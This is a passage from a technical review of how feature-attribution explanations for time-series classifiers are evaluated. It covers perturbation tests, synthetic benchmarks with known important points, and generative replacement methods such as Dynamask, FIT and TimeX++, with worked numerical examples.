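Kurtosis alone doesn't show whether a method succeeds or fails on most signals. For example, if the drop is 1 for 90 of 100 signals and 0 for the other 10, the skewness is −2.67 and the excess kurtosis is 5.1. If the drop is 1 for only 10 signals and 0 for the other 90, the skewness is +2.67 but the kurtosis is the same. When Wei and colleagues added noise to the artificial data, KernelSHAP had the highest kurtosis of the six methods for convolutional and recurrent networks because nearly all its drops were close to zero. They recommend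 checking the average first and looking at the spread only if the average is good.

They applied these measures to 20 public datasets, including FordA, Wafer and the right bundle branch block ECGs. DeepLiftSHAP had the best averages and the most consistent results for convolutional networks, and Shapley sampling did for recurrent networks and transformers. For those last two architectures, most other methods worked well on some datasets and poorly on others. KernelSHAP had the lowest average on every dataset.

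A good explanation can still produce a small drop, since a network's confidence in a signal's class may be so high that losing a few important points barely changes its output. To examine this, Wei and colleagues trained a transformer on the artificial data to give less confident predictions when the two frequencies added up to nearly 60. The drops became more consistent, but the ranking of the attribution methods stayed the same.

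Artefacts could also contribute to the spread, because each signal gets a mask of a different shape. Wei and colleagues describe masked training as the solution to distribution shift, but they do not state whether they trained their own networks on masked signals. They fill the gaps with the same kind of noise as Turbé and colleagues. The noise hardly changed the output in the two recordings with scattered masks, which is mildly reassuring. However, these recordings don't show how the same network would respond to a long block of noise in a part of the signal that doesn't matter.

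## Tests on synthetic signals with known important points

To be sure which parts of a signal matter, researchers can generate the signals themselves. The usual recipe is

signal = background + planted feature

The background might be noise, a random walk or a seasonal pattern, and it follows the same rule in every class. The planted feature, such as a pulse or a short wave, is zero outside a known window and differs between the classes, so a good explanation should give its highest scores to points inside that window. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that generates such signals, records the windows and measures how well a set of scores matches them. Comparing scores with a window doesn't alter the signal, so this test creates no out-of-distribution inputs, although the attribution method may have created some when computing the scores.

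Knowing the rules that generated a signal also helps when a test alters it, because one can replace the planted feature with newly generated background. Conditional replacement, which is hard for real recordings, also becomes possible. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that one can calculate the conditional distributions exactly when the data distribution is known.

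### Boxes in fifty channels

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built the first large benchmark of this kind in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each synthetic recording had 50 channels and 50 time steps and contained a box of informative values. In most designs, they added 1 to every value in the box for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. In some, the box's position determined the class instead. The box covered more than 35% of the values in the normal designs, under 10% in the small ones and under 5% in those that imitate rare anomalies. They combined ten designs with seven kinds of background, from independent Gaussian noise to autoregressive signals, to make 70 datasets.

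They trained two kinds of recurrent network, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer, and reported results for networks with an accuracy above 95%. They compared ten attribution methods with random scores. For each method, they selected the top-ranked values that together held a given share of the total relevance, replaced them with draws from the process that had generated the data, and measured the accuracy. They also compared the selected values with the answer key:

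precision = relevance of the selected values in the box / relevance of all selected values

recall = relevance of the selected values in the box / relevance of all values in the box

Suppose two values in the box have scores of 0.5 and 0.1, and two outside it have scores of 0.3 and 0.1. The values with scores of 0.5 and 0.3 make up the top 80% of the relevance, so precision is 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 and recall is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83.

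Most methods found the right time steps but not the right channels. At an important time step, nearly every channel received a high score, so recall across channels was very high and precision very low. The kind of network affected the results more than the attribution method did. When Ismail and colleagues gave the same data to an ordinary convolutional network as an image, the attribution maps picked out the informative values.

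A steep fall in accuracy was also a poor guide to whether a method had found the box. In most cases, the methods with the steepest falls had the lowest precision and recall. This suggests that perturbation tests in general may mislead, because the researchers had made the replacement values as ordinary as they could.

Ismail and colleagues conclude that drawing replacements from the original distribution avoids any shift between training and test data. This is true of individual values when the background is independent noise, but not of whole recordings. Every training recording contained a complete box, while masking produces recordings with half a box or none, and the training data did not determine the model's output for those. An autoregressive background adds a second problem unless each draw takes its neighbours into account. For their setting of φ = 0.9, an independent draw makes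 the typical step from the replaced reading to the next about three times as large.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, separates the two questions that the methods confuse:

1. Set all channels to zero at one time step, recompute the whole map of scores, and add up the absolute changes. This gives a score for that time step.
2. For the time steps that score above a threshold, do the same with one channel at a time.
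3. Multiply the two scores.

With plain gradients and the temporal convolutional network, rescaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for a box in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving box. The best of the three methods without rescaling reached 0.344 and 0.288. Rescaling didn't help SmoothGrad. Rescaling is also slow, because one explanation requires about 300 maps instead of one if a tenth of the time steps pass the threshold. It masks with zeros, so the explanation can contain artefacts even if the test doesn't. In these data, zero at least lies halfway between the raised and the lowered box.

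### Two tests of the same explanations

Baer and colleagues, who had found large class differences in benchmark data, looked for their cause in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* They planted one of four features in Gaussian noise: a constant shift in level, a pulse, a sine wave with a period of 10 steps, or a rising trend. The window could lie anywhere in the 150 steps, so its position revealed nothing about the class. The two classes contained the same kind of feature and differed in only one respect:

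| Contrast | Class 0 | Class 1 | Same in both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Height 1 | Height 2 | 60 steps long |
| Duration | 30 steps long | 60 steps long | Height 2 |

The tests used eight datasets, each with 1,000 training and 300 test signals. A ResNet and an InceptionTime network were trained on each dataset. Both were at least 90% accurate, except for InceptionTime on pulses of different heights (72%). Every test prediction was explained with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

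To compare an explanation with the answer key, they went down its ranking and recorded precision and recall at every point, this time counting time steps without weighting them. They then adjusted the area under the resulting curve for the length of the window:

adjusted area = (area − share of steps in the window) / (1 − share of steps in the window)

The adjusted area is 0 on average for random scores and 1 for perfect scores. If the window covers 60 of the 150 steps, a fraction of 0.4, and the area is 0.7, the adjusted area is (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.5.

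They also calculated ordinary degradation scores for the same explanations, replacing one step at a time with zero or with Gaussian noise until they had replaced as many steps as the window contained. These are the results for sine waves of different heights, with class 0 first and class 1 second:

| Network and method | Adjusted area | Degradation score, zeros | Degradation score, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
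| ResNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.17 / 0.26 | 0.78 / −0.07 | 0.55 / −0.07 |
| ResNet, occlusion | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.23 |
| InceptionTime, Integrated Gradients | 0.26 / 0.65 | 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.38 / 0.41 |
| InceptionTime, occlusion | 0.22 / 0.68 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.43 |

Judged against the known important points, the explanations were better for class 1, the class with the taller or longer feature, in seven of the eight datasets. But their degradation scores were better for class 0 in six of the eight. Within a dataset and class, the rank correlation between the two measures across signals ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so the degradation score was almost no help in telling which of two explanations had found the window.

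Baer and colleagues conclude that the two tests measure different aspects of an explanation, but in their detailed results the conflict also depends heavily on the network. Averaged over methods and replacements, the ResNet's degradation scores were higher for class 0 in all six datasets with pulses, waves or trends. InceptionTime's were higher for class 0 in only two, and in the other four they agreed with the answer key about which class was explained better. A fixed difference between what the two tests measure can't fully explain why the networks differ. The ResNet may simply have assigned most altered signals to class 1, as the networks for the engine data seemed to do with one of their classes.

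### A replacement that resembles one class

A small example shows how a replacement value can produce such a class difference. Suppose a machine's readings in the window from time 41 to time 50 are near 0 when it is quiet and near 2 when it is loud. A network gives "loud" a probability of 0.95 if the average in the window is above 1, and otherwise gives "quiet" a probability of 0.95. A perfect explanation marks the window for both classes.

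We then replace ten readings with zeros, one at a time. For a loud machine, the most-relevant-first curve falls from 0.95 to 0.05 at the fifth replacement, while the least-relevant-first curve stays at 0.95. The degradation score is 6 × 0.90 / 10 = 0.54. For a quiet machine, zeros are consistent with the network's prediction, so neither curve moves and the score is 0. If we fill with 2 instead, the quiet machine scores 0.45 and the loud one scores 0. Both explanations are perfect throughout, as a comparison with the answer key would show.

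Something like this may have happened with the sine waves, because of how Baer and colleagues prepared the data. They standardised the signals before training. If they did this for each signal separately, as their description implies, a taller wave makes the background quieter, because the wave increases the standard deviation by which they divide. For 60 steps of a wave with height A,

variance of the signal = 1 + 0.4 × A²/2

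which is 1.2 for class 0 and 1.8 for class 1. The background noise then has a standard deviation of 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. The noise they used as a replacement had a standard deviation of 1, so it resembled the background of class 0 more. A run of zeros has no variation at all, which is closer to the quiet background of class 1.

Switching from noise to zeros should therefore push altered signals towards class 1. In the two sine datasets, the switch raised the degradation score of class 0 by 0.12 to 0.25 in all twelve combinations of dataset, network and attribution method, while the score of class 1 never changed by more than 0.10. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the degradation score is the difference between two curves, and a push towards class 1 could lower both.

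### Is the answer key right?

The same calculation suggests that the answer key may be incomplete. If the background is quieter in class 1, it also carries information about the class, and a classifier that saw only the 90 background readings could in principle be right more than nine times in ten. An explanation that marked the background as important could then be faithful to the classifier and still score badly.

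Baer's description of the software states that all such tests assume an accurate model probably uses the planted feature if that feature is the only information about the class. Baer warns that differences in the statistics of the signals can break this assumption, since the model may learn to use those instead. *OpenXAI* (2022) makes a more general objection, which it credits to Lukas Faber and colleagues. An explanation is supposed to describe the model, but a model trained on synthetic data may not follow the rule that generated the data.

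A network may also use only part of the planted feature. For example, it could detect a shift in level using only the two jumps at its ends. If the network uses 6 of the 60 steps in the window, a perfectly faithful explanation that ranks those 6 first and the rest at random would have an adjusted area of only about 0.19. Baer and colleagues suspect that reliance on such jumps explains their low scores for level shifts.

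In the datasets with different durations, the information about class 0 lies partly outside its window. Both classes contain at least 30 steps of the same wave, and class 0 differs in that the wave then stops. A network could reasonably base its prediction on the silence just after the wave, but the answer key marks those steps as unimportant. This could be one reason explanations of class 0 did worse on these datasets.

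Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, deal with both problems for images. They first assign the labels of real photographs at random, so that nothing in the original photographs helps to predict the label. They then alter the photographs of one class, for example by adding a watermark. Any network that does much better than chance must be using the alteration. Because a network can also use the absence of an alteration as evidence, they count as important every region that the alteration would change in any class. If a watermark is at the top in one class and at the bottom in the other, both places count as important in every image.

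They trained 100 networks this way to tell similar birds apart, and 70% of them were more than 95% accurate. Nearly all the relevance should then have fallen in the altered regions, but none of the five attribution methods consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, with 69% of its relevance on regions that covered 40% of the image on average. One could run the same test on real heartbeats by shuffling the diagnoses and adding a small notch to one class, which would also avoid artificial backgrounds.

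Even an answer key of known important points shows only where the information is, not how much the network relies on each part. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) illustrates this with linear models of two features. When both weights are positive and the first is larger, several common measures of agreement with the key give an explanation the same score, whether the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 or almost equal.

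Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, establish the ground truth by measuring how much each part of the input affects the model's output. They start from silhouettes of artificial birds and turn each outline into a signal by recording the distance from the bird's centre to successive points on its edge. To measure the importance of a wing, they remove it from the picture, trace the new outline and record how much the model's output falls. The altered signal still represents the outline of a bird. In the image benchmark that they build on, the training data also include birds with missing parts, so the model has seen such inputs before.

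They compared the explanations with this key using an overlap score, which is 1 for a perfect match. RISE reached 0.52, LIME reached 0.44, and two versions of a Shapley method that scores whole segments reached 0.39 and 0.42. KernelSHAP reached only 0.007, which is expected given the earlier tests, because it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature. RISE may have benefited from masking smooth stretches of the signal, which is close to removing a part.

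Their answer key isn't perfect either. Removing a wing usually shortens the outline and moves everything after the wing to an earlier time step, so the fall in output may partly reflect that shift. The classifier was also weak, with an F1 score of 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reply that a part's importance is well defined even for an inaccurate model, which is correct if the aim is to explain the model rather than the birds.

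### When should two tests agree?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that tests can conflict without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different behaviours of the model. A heatmap is meant to describe the model's behaviour but doesn't specify which behaviour, so the designer of a test has to choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the responses.

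They prove the point with a model of four features whose output is 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations then each win one test:

| Scores for the four features | Error in predicting the single falls (low is good) | Fall when only the top two remain (low is good) | Fall when the top two are removed (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
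| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet its top two features are nearly useless on their own. Because the features interact, no explanation can score best on all three tests, even with no noise and no out-of-distribution inputs.

By this standard, comparing scores with a planted window doesn't test faithfulness, because the comparison doesn't involve running the model. We should expect it to agree with a perturbation test only if the network uses the whole window and nothing else, every step in the window contributes to the output, and the replacement is neutral for both classes. The datasets of Baer and colleagues probably failed more than one of these conditions, so their results can't show that the degradation score was the test at fault. But a difference in what the two tests measure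 is a weaker explanation for the effect of switching the replacement from noise to zeros, because someone asking which steps the network relies on wouldn't expect the answer for one class to depend on the replacement.

The error in the second column of the table is a measure called infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced. Let I be a list of the amounts subtracted from each value of the input x, and let φ be the list of importance scores. Then

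infidelity = average over I of [ I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Here I·φ is the sum of each amount times its score, which is the change in output that the explanation predicts. The other part is the actual change. The user has to choose the distribution of I, and the result can depend entirely on that choice.

The earlier network outputs 1 when at least one of two pulses is present. In this example, the input contains both pulses, each a single reading of height 1. One explanation gives each pulse a score of 0.5, and another gives each a score of 0. If the perturbation I removes one pulse at a time, the output never changes, so the first explanation has an infidelity of 0.25 and the second has 0. If it removes both pulses together, the output falls by 1, so the first explanation has an infidelity of 0 and the second has 1.

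Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods give the best possible explanation for particular choices of the perturbation I. The gradient is best for tiny changes to single values, occlusion scores for setting single values to zero, and Shapley values for removing random groups with suitable weights. These results make precise the worry that feature ablation does well because it resembles the test. For images, they preferred to remove random squares instead of scattered pixels. On handwritten digits, an explanation fitted to such squares had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for KernelSHAP and 1.88 for Integrated Gradients. When they removed pixels in the way that defines Shapley values, KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity.

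An explanation can even have an infidelity of zero and consist only of artefacts. The earlier fault detector reports a fault whenever a single reading in its flat signal is changed from 2 to zero. A score of 0.5 for every reading predicts this perfectly, because 2 × 0.5 = 1, although no reading differs from the others.

The infidelity measure did well when the alterations matched the question people had to answer. Yeh and colleagues trained two networks on captioned pictures of birds and frogs. One relied on the picture and the other on the caption, which they confirmed by testing each network on pictures and captions separately. Sixteen people then had to tell from the explanations whether a network used the picture or the caption. They were right 88% of the time with explanations that minimised infidelity for removing one or the other, and between 47% and 53% of the time with three gradient-based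 methods. Removing the whole picture or the whole caption was the right alteration because the participants had to choose between the two. The relevant parts of a heartbeat are harder to list in advance, and removing one still leaves a gap to fill.

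## Generating realistic replacements

A masked signal stays close to the training data if we fill the gap with values that the recording could plausibly have contained there. Some explanation methods take these values from nearby times, while others train a second neural network to produce them.

### Averages of nearby readings

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, fade each reading towards an average of its neighbours. Their method, Dynamask, gives every reading a mask value m between 0 (replace) and 1 (keep). In one version, the model receives

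altered reading = m × original reading + (1 − m) × average of the readings within W steps

Dynamask finds the important readings by adjusting the mask values so that the output stays close to the original when only a chosen share of the readings is kept. It also penalises masks whose values jump between neighbouring times.

One test of Dynamask used artificial signals with three channels and a hidden state that switches back and forth. One channel determines the label in one state and another channel in the other, so exactly a third of the readings matter. Dynamask marked 32% of the readings as important, and Integrated Gradients marked 87%. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.85 for Dynamask and 0.79 for Integrated Gradients, and no other method exceeded 0.70.

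Like linear interpolation, nearby averages remove sharp features much better than slow ones. With W = 2, a one-reading spike of height 1 in a flat signal shrinks to 0.2, but a sine wave with a period of 50 steps keeps 98% of its height. A larger W removes more of the wave, but the replacement then approaches the overall mean and no longer fits its surroundings.

### Drawing replacements from a learned distribution

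Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, train a generator to predict the next readings from the earlier ones. Their method, FIT, explains models that update their prediction at every time step, such as a running estimate of a patient's risk. To score a channel, FIT keeps its newest reading and draws the newest readings of the other channels from the generator, given the past and the kept reading. The score is

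score = KL(new prediction, previous prediction) − KL(new prediction, prediction with only this reading kept)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two sets of class probabilities p and q, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the classes, and it is zero when p and q are identical. Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which gives a divergence of 0.832. If the average prediction is 0.7 when FIT keeps only the new heart rate, the remaining divergence is 0.026, and subtracting it from 0.832 gives heart rate a score of 0.81. If the average prediction is 0.25 when FIT keeps only the new blood pressure, blood pressure scores 0.17.

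FIT did best on signals with a hidden state like those above. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.171, compared with 0.041 for Integrated Gradients. The ground truth marked only the moments when the state changed as important, which suits FIT because it scores changes in the prediction. When Crabbé and van der Schaar counted the relevant channel as important at every time step, FIT's average precision was 0.44, half that of Dynamask.

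More realistic replacements didn't always help. In a simpler task, where the model had to report the first spike in one channel, FIT scored 0.866, while replacing readings with random values from the same channel's distribution scored 0.932. Tonekaboni and colleagues had criticised such replacements because they could be unlikely in context, but a model that detects large spikes may not be sensitive to small mismatches.

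Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023), in *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*, keep the rest of the signal and regenerate the part in question:

output without segment S = average of f(rest of the signal, new S), with new S drawn from its distribution given the rest

This method is a form of conditional replacement in which a generative model approximates the unknown distribution. It then searches for the smallest set of readings whose replacement changes the output the most. It considers groups of readings because replacing one part at a time can miss joint effects, as with the earlier network that needs only one of two pulses.

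A signal with three channels and 80 time steps has 2²⁴⁰ possible subsets of readings, so Meng and colleagues use a greedy search that works on segments. They found smaller critical sets than existing methods did. A smaller set is easier to read, but it is convincing evidence of faithfulness only if the replacements are realistic. Hase and colleagues found with text that unfamiliar inputs can make it easier to find small sets with extreme effects.

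### Learning the replacement and the mask together

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, replaces Dynamask's fixed average with the output of a recurrent network that reads the whole signal in both directions. In this method, Extrmask,

altered signal = m × x + (1 − m) × N(x)

where N is the new network. Extrmask trains N and the mask together to minimise

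size of m + size of N(x) + change in the model's output

Without the middle term, N could copy the original signal. The mask could then be zero everywhere without changing the output, and the explanation would mark no part of the signal as important.

On signals with a hidden state, Extrmask averaged 0.885 precision and 0.781 recall, compared with 0.711 and 0.763 for Dynamask. Crabbé and van der Schaar reported 0.88 precision and 0.70 recall for Dynamask on a similar dataset, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in precision would carry over to other setups.

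This objective doesn't require N(x) to look like a real signal, and its middle term pulls N(x) towards zero. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) argues that such replacements may be out of distribution, or may not be counterfactual, meaning they don't show the model a real alternative. Its method trains the replacements to resemble signals from a different class while staying within the range of the real samples.

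### How TimeX++ works

TimeX, a 2023 method by Queen and colleagues, fills gaps with noise and fine-tunes a copy of the classifier to handle the filled signals. This requires access to the classifier's weights, and the copy may learn to predict the label from the mask. *TimeX++* (2024) keeps the original classifier and changes the signal instead. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* extends this approach to counterfactual explanations.

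TimeX++ is based on the information bottleneck, the principle that an explanation should contain as little of the signal as possible while still determining the prediction. It works as follows:

1. The mask extractor, a transformer, reads the signal and gives every reading a probability π of being kept. Sampling from these probabilities gives a mask M of ones and zeros. Sampling blocks gradients, so the training skips this step when it computes them.
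2. A reference signal keeps the selected readings and fills the rest with noise that has the dataset's mean and variance.
3. The generator reads the original signal and the mask, and produces a complete new signal.
4. The original classifier makes a prediction for the new signal.

The training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Label consistency | Difference between the classifier's predictions for the original and generated signals |
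| Compactness | Sum over readings of π log(π/r) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − r)) |
| Continuity | Average difference between the probabilities of neighbouring readings |
| Distribution | KL divergence between the generated and the real signals |
| Reference distance | Mean squared difference between the generated signal and the reference |

The 2026 paper says that the compactness term makes the mask small and decisive. But at the paper's default of r = 0.5 for attribution, the term is smallest when every probability is one half, and it penalises 0.1 and 0.9 equally. If a reading doesn't affect the other terms, the compactness term therefore pulls its probability towards one half rather than zero.

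The reference distance also pulls the gaps towards the dataset's mean. The generator has no access to the noise in the reference, so outputting the mean of the noise minimises the expected squared difference. The other loss terms then adjust the result.

The paper tested TimeX++ by removing one term at a time. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for two artificial datasets with known answers and for ECGs, where the QRS complex counts as the correct answer.

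| Version | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.891 | 0.759 | 0.660 |
| No distribution term | 0.830 | 0.748 | 0.642 |
| No reference distance | 0.194 | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| No label consistency | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.621 |

The distribution term, which is meant to keep the signals realistic, makes only a small difference. The reference distance matters far more, probably because without it the generator can copy the original signal regardless of the mask.

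The result without label consistency is more worrying, because the extractor still reaches 0.621 on the ECGs even though none of the remaining terms involves the classifier. This is well above the 0.472 for TimeX and the 0.418 for Integrated Gradients, both of which use the classifier. A method can therefore find the QRS complex without learning anything about the network it is supposed to explain.

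One possible reason is that the reference distance can't fall to zero where the reference contains noise. Keeping the readings that vary most between recordings incurs a smaller penalty, and those readings are likely to be in the QRS complex. The artificial datasets provide better evidence that TimeX++ uses the classifier, because its scores on them fall sharply without label consistency.

### The realism table

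The paper uses three measures to compare altered signals with real ones. A kernel density estimate places a small bump around every real signal and adds up the bumps. The logarithm of the total at an altered signal is its score, and a higher score is supposed to be better. KL divergence compares the distributions of real and altered signals, and lower is better. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also compares the two sets, using a measure of similarity between pairs of signals:

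MMD² = average similarity of two real signals + average similarity of two altered signals − 2 × average similarity of a real and an altered signal

| Dataset and measure | Zeros | Mean | Noise | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes, log density | −36.7 | −36.5 | −53.9 | −28.8 |
| FreqShapes, KL | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.289 | 0.096 |
| FreqShapes, MMD | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| SeqComb-UV, log density | −90.1 | −83.0 | −100.1 | −57.9 |
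| SeqComb-UV, KL | 0.399 | 0.325 | 0.498 | 0.060 |
| SeqComb-UV, MMD | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.009 | 0.078 |
| SeqComb-MV, log density | −257.0 | −230.3 | −260.2 | −191.3 |
| SeqComb-MV, KL | 0.739 | 0.455 | 0.721 | 0.038 |
| SeqComb-MV, MMD | 0.248 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| LowVar, log density | −432.0 | −429.3 | −474.5 | −426.4 |
| LowVar, KL | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.976 | 0.538 |
| LowVar, MMD | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.104 | 0.073 |

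TimeX++ has the best value in 11 of the 12 rows, though its lead on LowVar is small. On SeqComb-UV, noise has the best MMD but the worst density and KL divergence, so the ranking depends on the measure. The noise has the right mean and variance at each time step but lacks the dependence between neighbouring readings. MMD can fail to detect this if its similarity measure is not sensitive to it.

A signal can have a high estimated density without being realistic. In recordings of 100 independent readings with mean zero and variance one, the squared distance between two recordings averages 200, but the squared distance between a recording and a flat line at zero averages only 100. A density estimate made of bumps centred on real recordings will therefore usually give the flat line a higher density than a new real recording, although no real recording is flat. Replacements should instead match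 the density of real signals that were not used to build the estimate, but the table does not include those signals.

MMD compares whole sets of signals, so a low value can occur even when a few signals are absurd. If 5% of the generated signals are absurd and the rest follow the real distribution, MMD is only a twentieth of what it would be if all of them were absurd. A generator could also ignore its input and return a random real recording every time. Given enough samples, both MMD and KL divergence would be close to zero, although the output would be unrelated to the readings that the mask had kept.

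In the table, filling gaps with zeros or noise usually moves signals further from the data than TimeX++ does, but this doesn't mean that each signal TimeX++ generates is plausible, or that the classifier responds to it as it does to its training data.

### Testing realistic explanations with unrealistic masks

Most real datasets have no ground-truth explanations, so the paper tested TimeX++ by replacing the top 10% of readings with the channel's average or with zeros. The values below match the scale of the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. A lower value is supposed to mean a better explanation.

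| Dataset and replacement | Random | Dynamask | TimeX | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM, mean | 0.979 | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.717 |
| PAM, zeros | 0.979 | 0.777 | 0.754 | 0.775 |
| Epilepsy, mean | 0.939 | 0.816 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Epilepsy, zeros | 0.940 | 0.361 | 0.454 | 0.355 |
| Boiler, mean | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.563 | 0.385 |
| Boiler, zeros | 0.895 | 0.555 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Wafer, mean | 0.993 | 0.488 | 0.463 | 0.410 |
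| Wafer, zeros | 0.992 | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.400 |
| Freezer, mean | 0.772 | 0.452 | 0.469 | 0.379 |
| Freezer, zeros | 0.775 | 0.355 | 0.465 | 0.377 |

TimeX++ has the lowest value in seven of the ten rows, and the random masks do almost no damage. However, this test brings back the problem that TimeX++ was designed to avoid. On Epilepsy, a set of brain recordings, changing the replacement from the mean to zeros lowers the TimeX++ score from 0.845 to 0.355, with the same classifier and explanations.

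Many of the values are also below 0.5, which means that the classifier tends to rank the classes in the wrong order. Losing information at random would only reduce it to guessing. Using an explanation to remove the evidence for the predicted class while leaving the evidence against it can bring the values below 0.5, but so can a replacement that resembles the other class.

The paper also masked the lowest-ranked readings first. TimeX++ beat the other methods on PAM and Boiler at every share of readings masked, and its performance on Epilepsy did not fall. This is more reassuring because an artefact would normally lower performance. However, a mask extractor that tends to select smooth, continuous regions may also create fewer edges.

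The new counterfactual version of TimeX++ changes only the readings selected by the mask and trains the generator to reach a chosen class. On Epilepsy, it succeeded 95% of the time with masks that covered 14% of the signal. CoMTE, which copies in segments from real recordings of the other class, always succeeded but changed nearly the whole signal. But on the ECGs, TimeX++ made a mean squared change about twice as large as CoMTE's (0.767 against 0.380). Changing fewer readings by larger amounts may make a beat less realistic, and the realism table doesn't cover these signals.

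### Editing learned patterns

Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, avoid masking individual readings. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each signal using a few patterns from a large learned dictionary and then reconstructs the signal from them. The basic loss is

squared reconstruction error + η × number of active patterns

A pattern is active only if its strength exceeds a learned threshold. To explain a prediction, Oublal and colleagues change a pattern's strength, decode the result into a complete signal and give that signal to the classifier. This avoids creating mask edges, and they argue that the decoded signals stay close to the original distribution. They report better results than existing methods on eight datasets.

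They also prove that the method ranks the effects of different edits correctly if its approximation errors are small enough. For example, if the true effects of two edits on the output are 0.30 and 0.25, the method ranks them correctly when each estimate is off by less than 0.025. The proof assumes small errors, so it can't guarantee that the decoder produces realistic signals after an edit. Reconstruction error is measured only on unedited signals, so a decoder could reproduce every training heartbeat well and still produce an impossible beat when someone switches off its P wave and strengthens its T wave.

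### When the generator restores the missing peak

A more realistic generator can make an explanation worse. In the earlier ventricular heartbeat example, replacing the QRS complex with a flat line lowered the output from 0.92 to 0.40, giving the complex a score of 0.52.

Now replace the flat line with a good generator. Premature ventricular beats usually have no P wave before them, and their T wave often points the opposite way from the QRS complex. The generator sees these signs and draws a wide, ventricular complex 90% of the time and a narrow one 10% of the time. Suppose the network looks only at the QRS complex and returns 0.92 for a wide one and 0.05 for a narrow one. Then

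average output = 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.83

The complex scores only 0.09, although the network uses nothing else. If the surrounding signal were less informative and the generator drew a wide complex half the time, the average output would be 0.485 and the score 0.435. The network relies on the complex equally in both cases, but the scores differ because the complex is easier to predict from its surroundings in the first.

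Enguehard defends letting a learned replacement restore a feature. He gives the example of a signal with regularly spaced spikes, followed by a larger one at the end. He considers the third spike very likely unimportant because it is part of the regular pattern, and a learned replacement should put another spike in its place. A blur or an average would remove the spike and could wrongly make it look important.

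We learn from this what the third spike adds to the rest of the signal, but not whether the network used it. We again have to choose between describing the data and describing the model.

Methods that search for a small set of readings to keep have a related problem. If the generator can rebuild the QRS complex from the T wave, keeping the T wave may be enough to preserve the output. The explanation would then mark the T wave as important, even though the network doesn't use it.

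FIT can make the same mistake with channels. If two channels are always identical and the model uses only the first, as in Janzing and colleagues' example, an accurate generator rebuilds the first from the second. The unused channel then gets the highest possible score.

*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* proposes choosing replacements from another class, which would reduce this problem. In the heartbeat example, a narrow complex lowers the output from 0.92 to 0.05, which shows that the network relies on the complex. However, only one in ten plausible replacements is narrow given these surroundings. If ventricular T waves never followed narrow complexes in the training data, the altered beat would be out of distribution again. The replacement has to differ enough to remove the information but still fit its surroundings, and for a highly predictable feature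 there may be no such replacement.

### When the generator writes the label back in

A generator that sees the whole signal can also restore the prediction using the readings it is supposed to hide. *TimeX++* discusses a similar problem in the mask extractor, called signalling, and Jethani and colleagues found one like it. Suppose every reading is independently −1 or 1, and the label is positive if one particular reading is 1. A bad extractor could encode the label by keeping some other reading, a −1 for positive signals and a 1 for negative ones.

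The 2024 paper solves this by evaluating the generated signal with the original classifier. That classifier has never learned this code, so the irrelevant value does not help it classify the signal. The 2026 paper also reports that TimeX++ gives more stable results than TimeX, which trains a copy of the classifier, and attributes this to avoiding label leakage.

The generator in TimeX++ receives the complete signal as well as the mask, so it can restore a relevant reading that the mask marks as hidden. In a signal of 200 readings where only one matters, restoring that reading adds only 1/200, or 0.005, to the average reference distance. If the generator leaves it at zero and the classifier can do no better than chance, the label-consistency loss in the 2024 version is about 0.22. With the weights used in the 2024 experiments, restoring the reading therefore gives a much lower loss than leaving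 it out.

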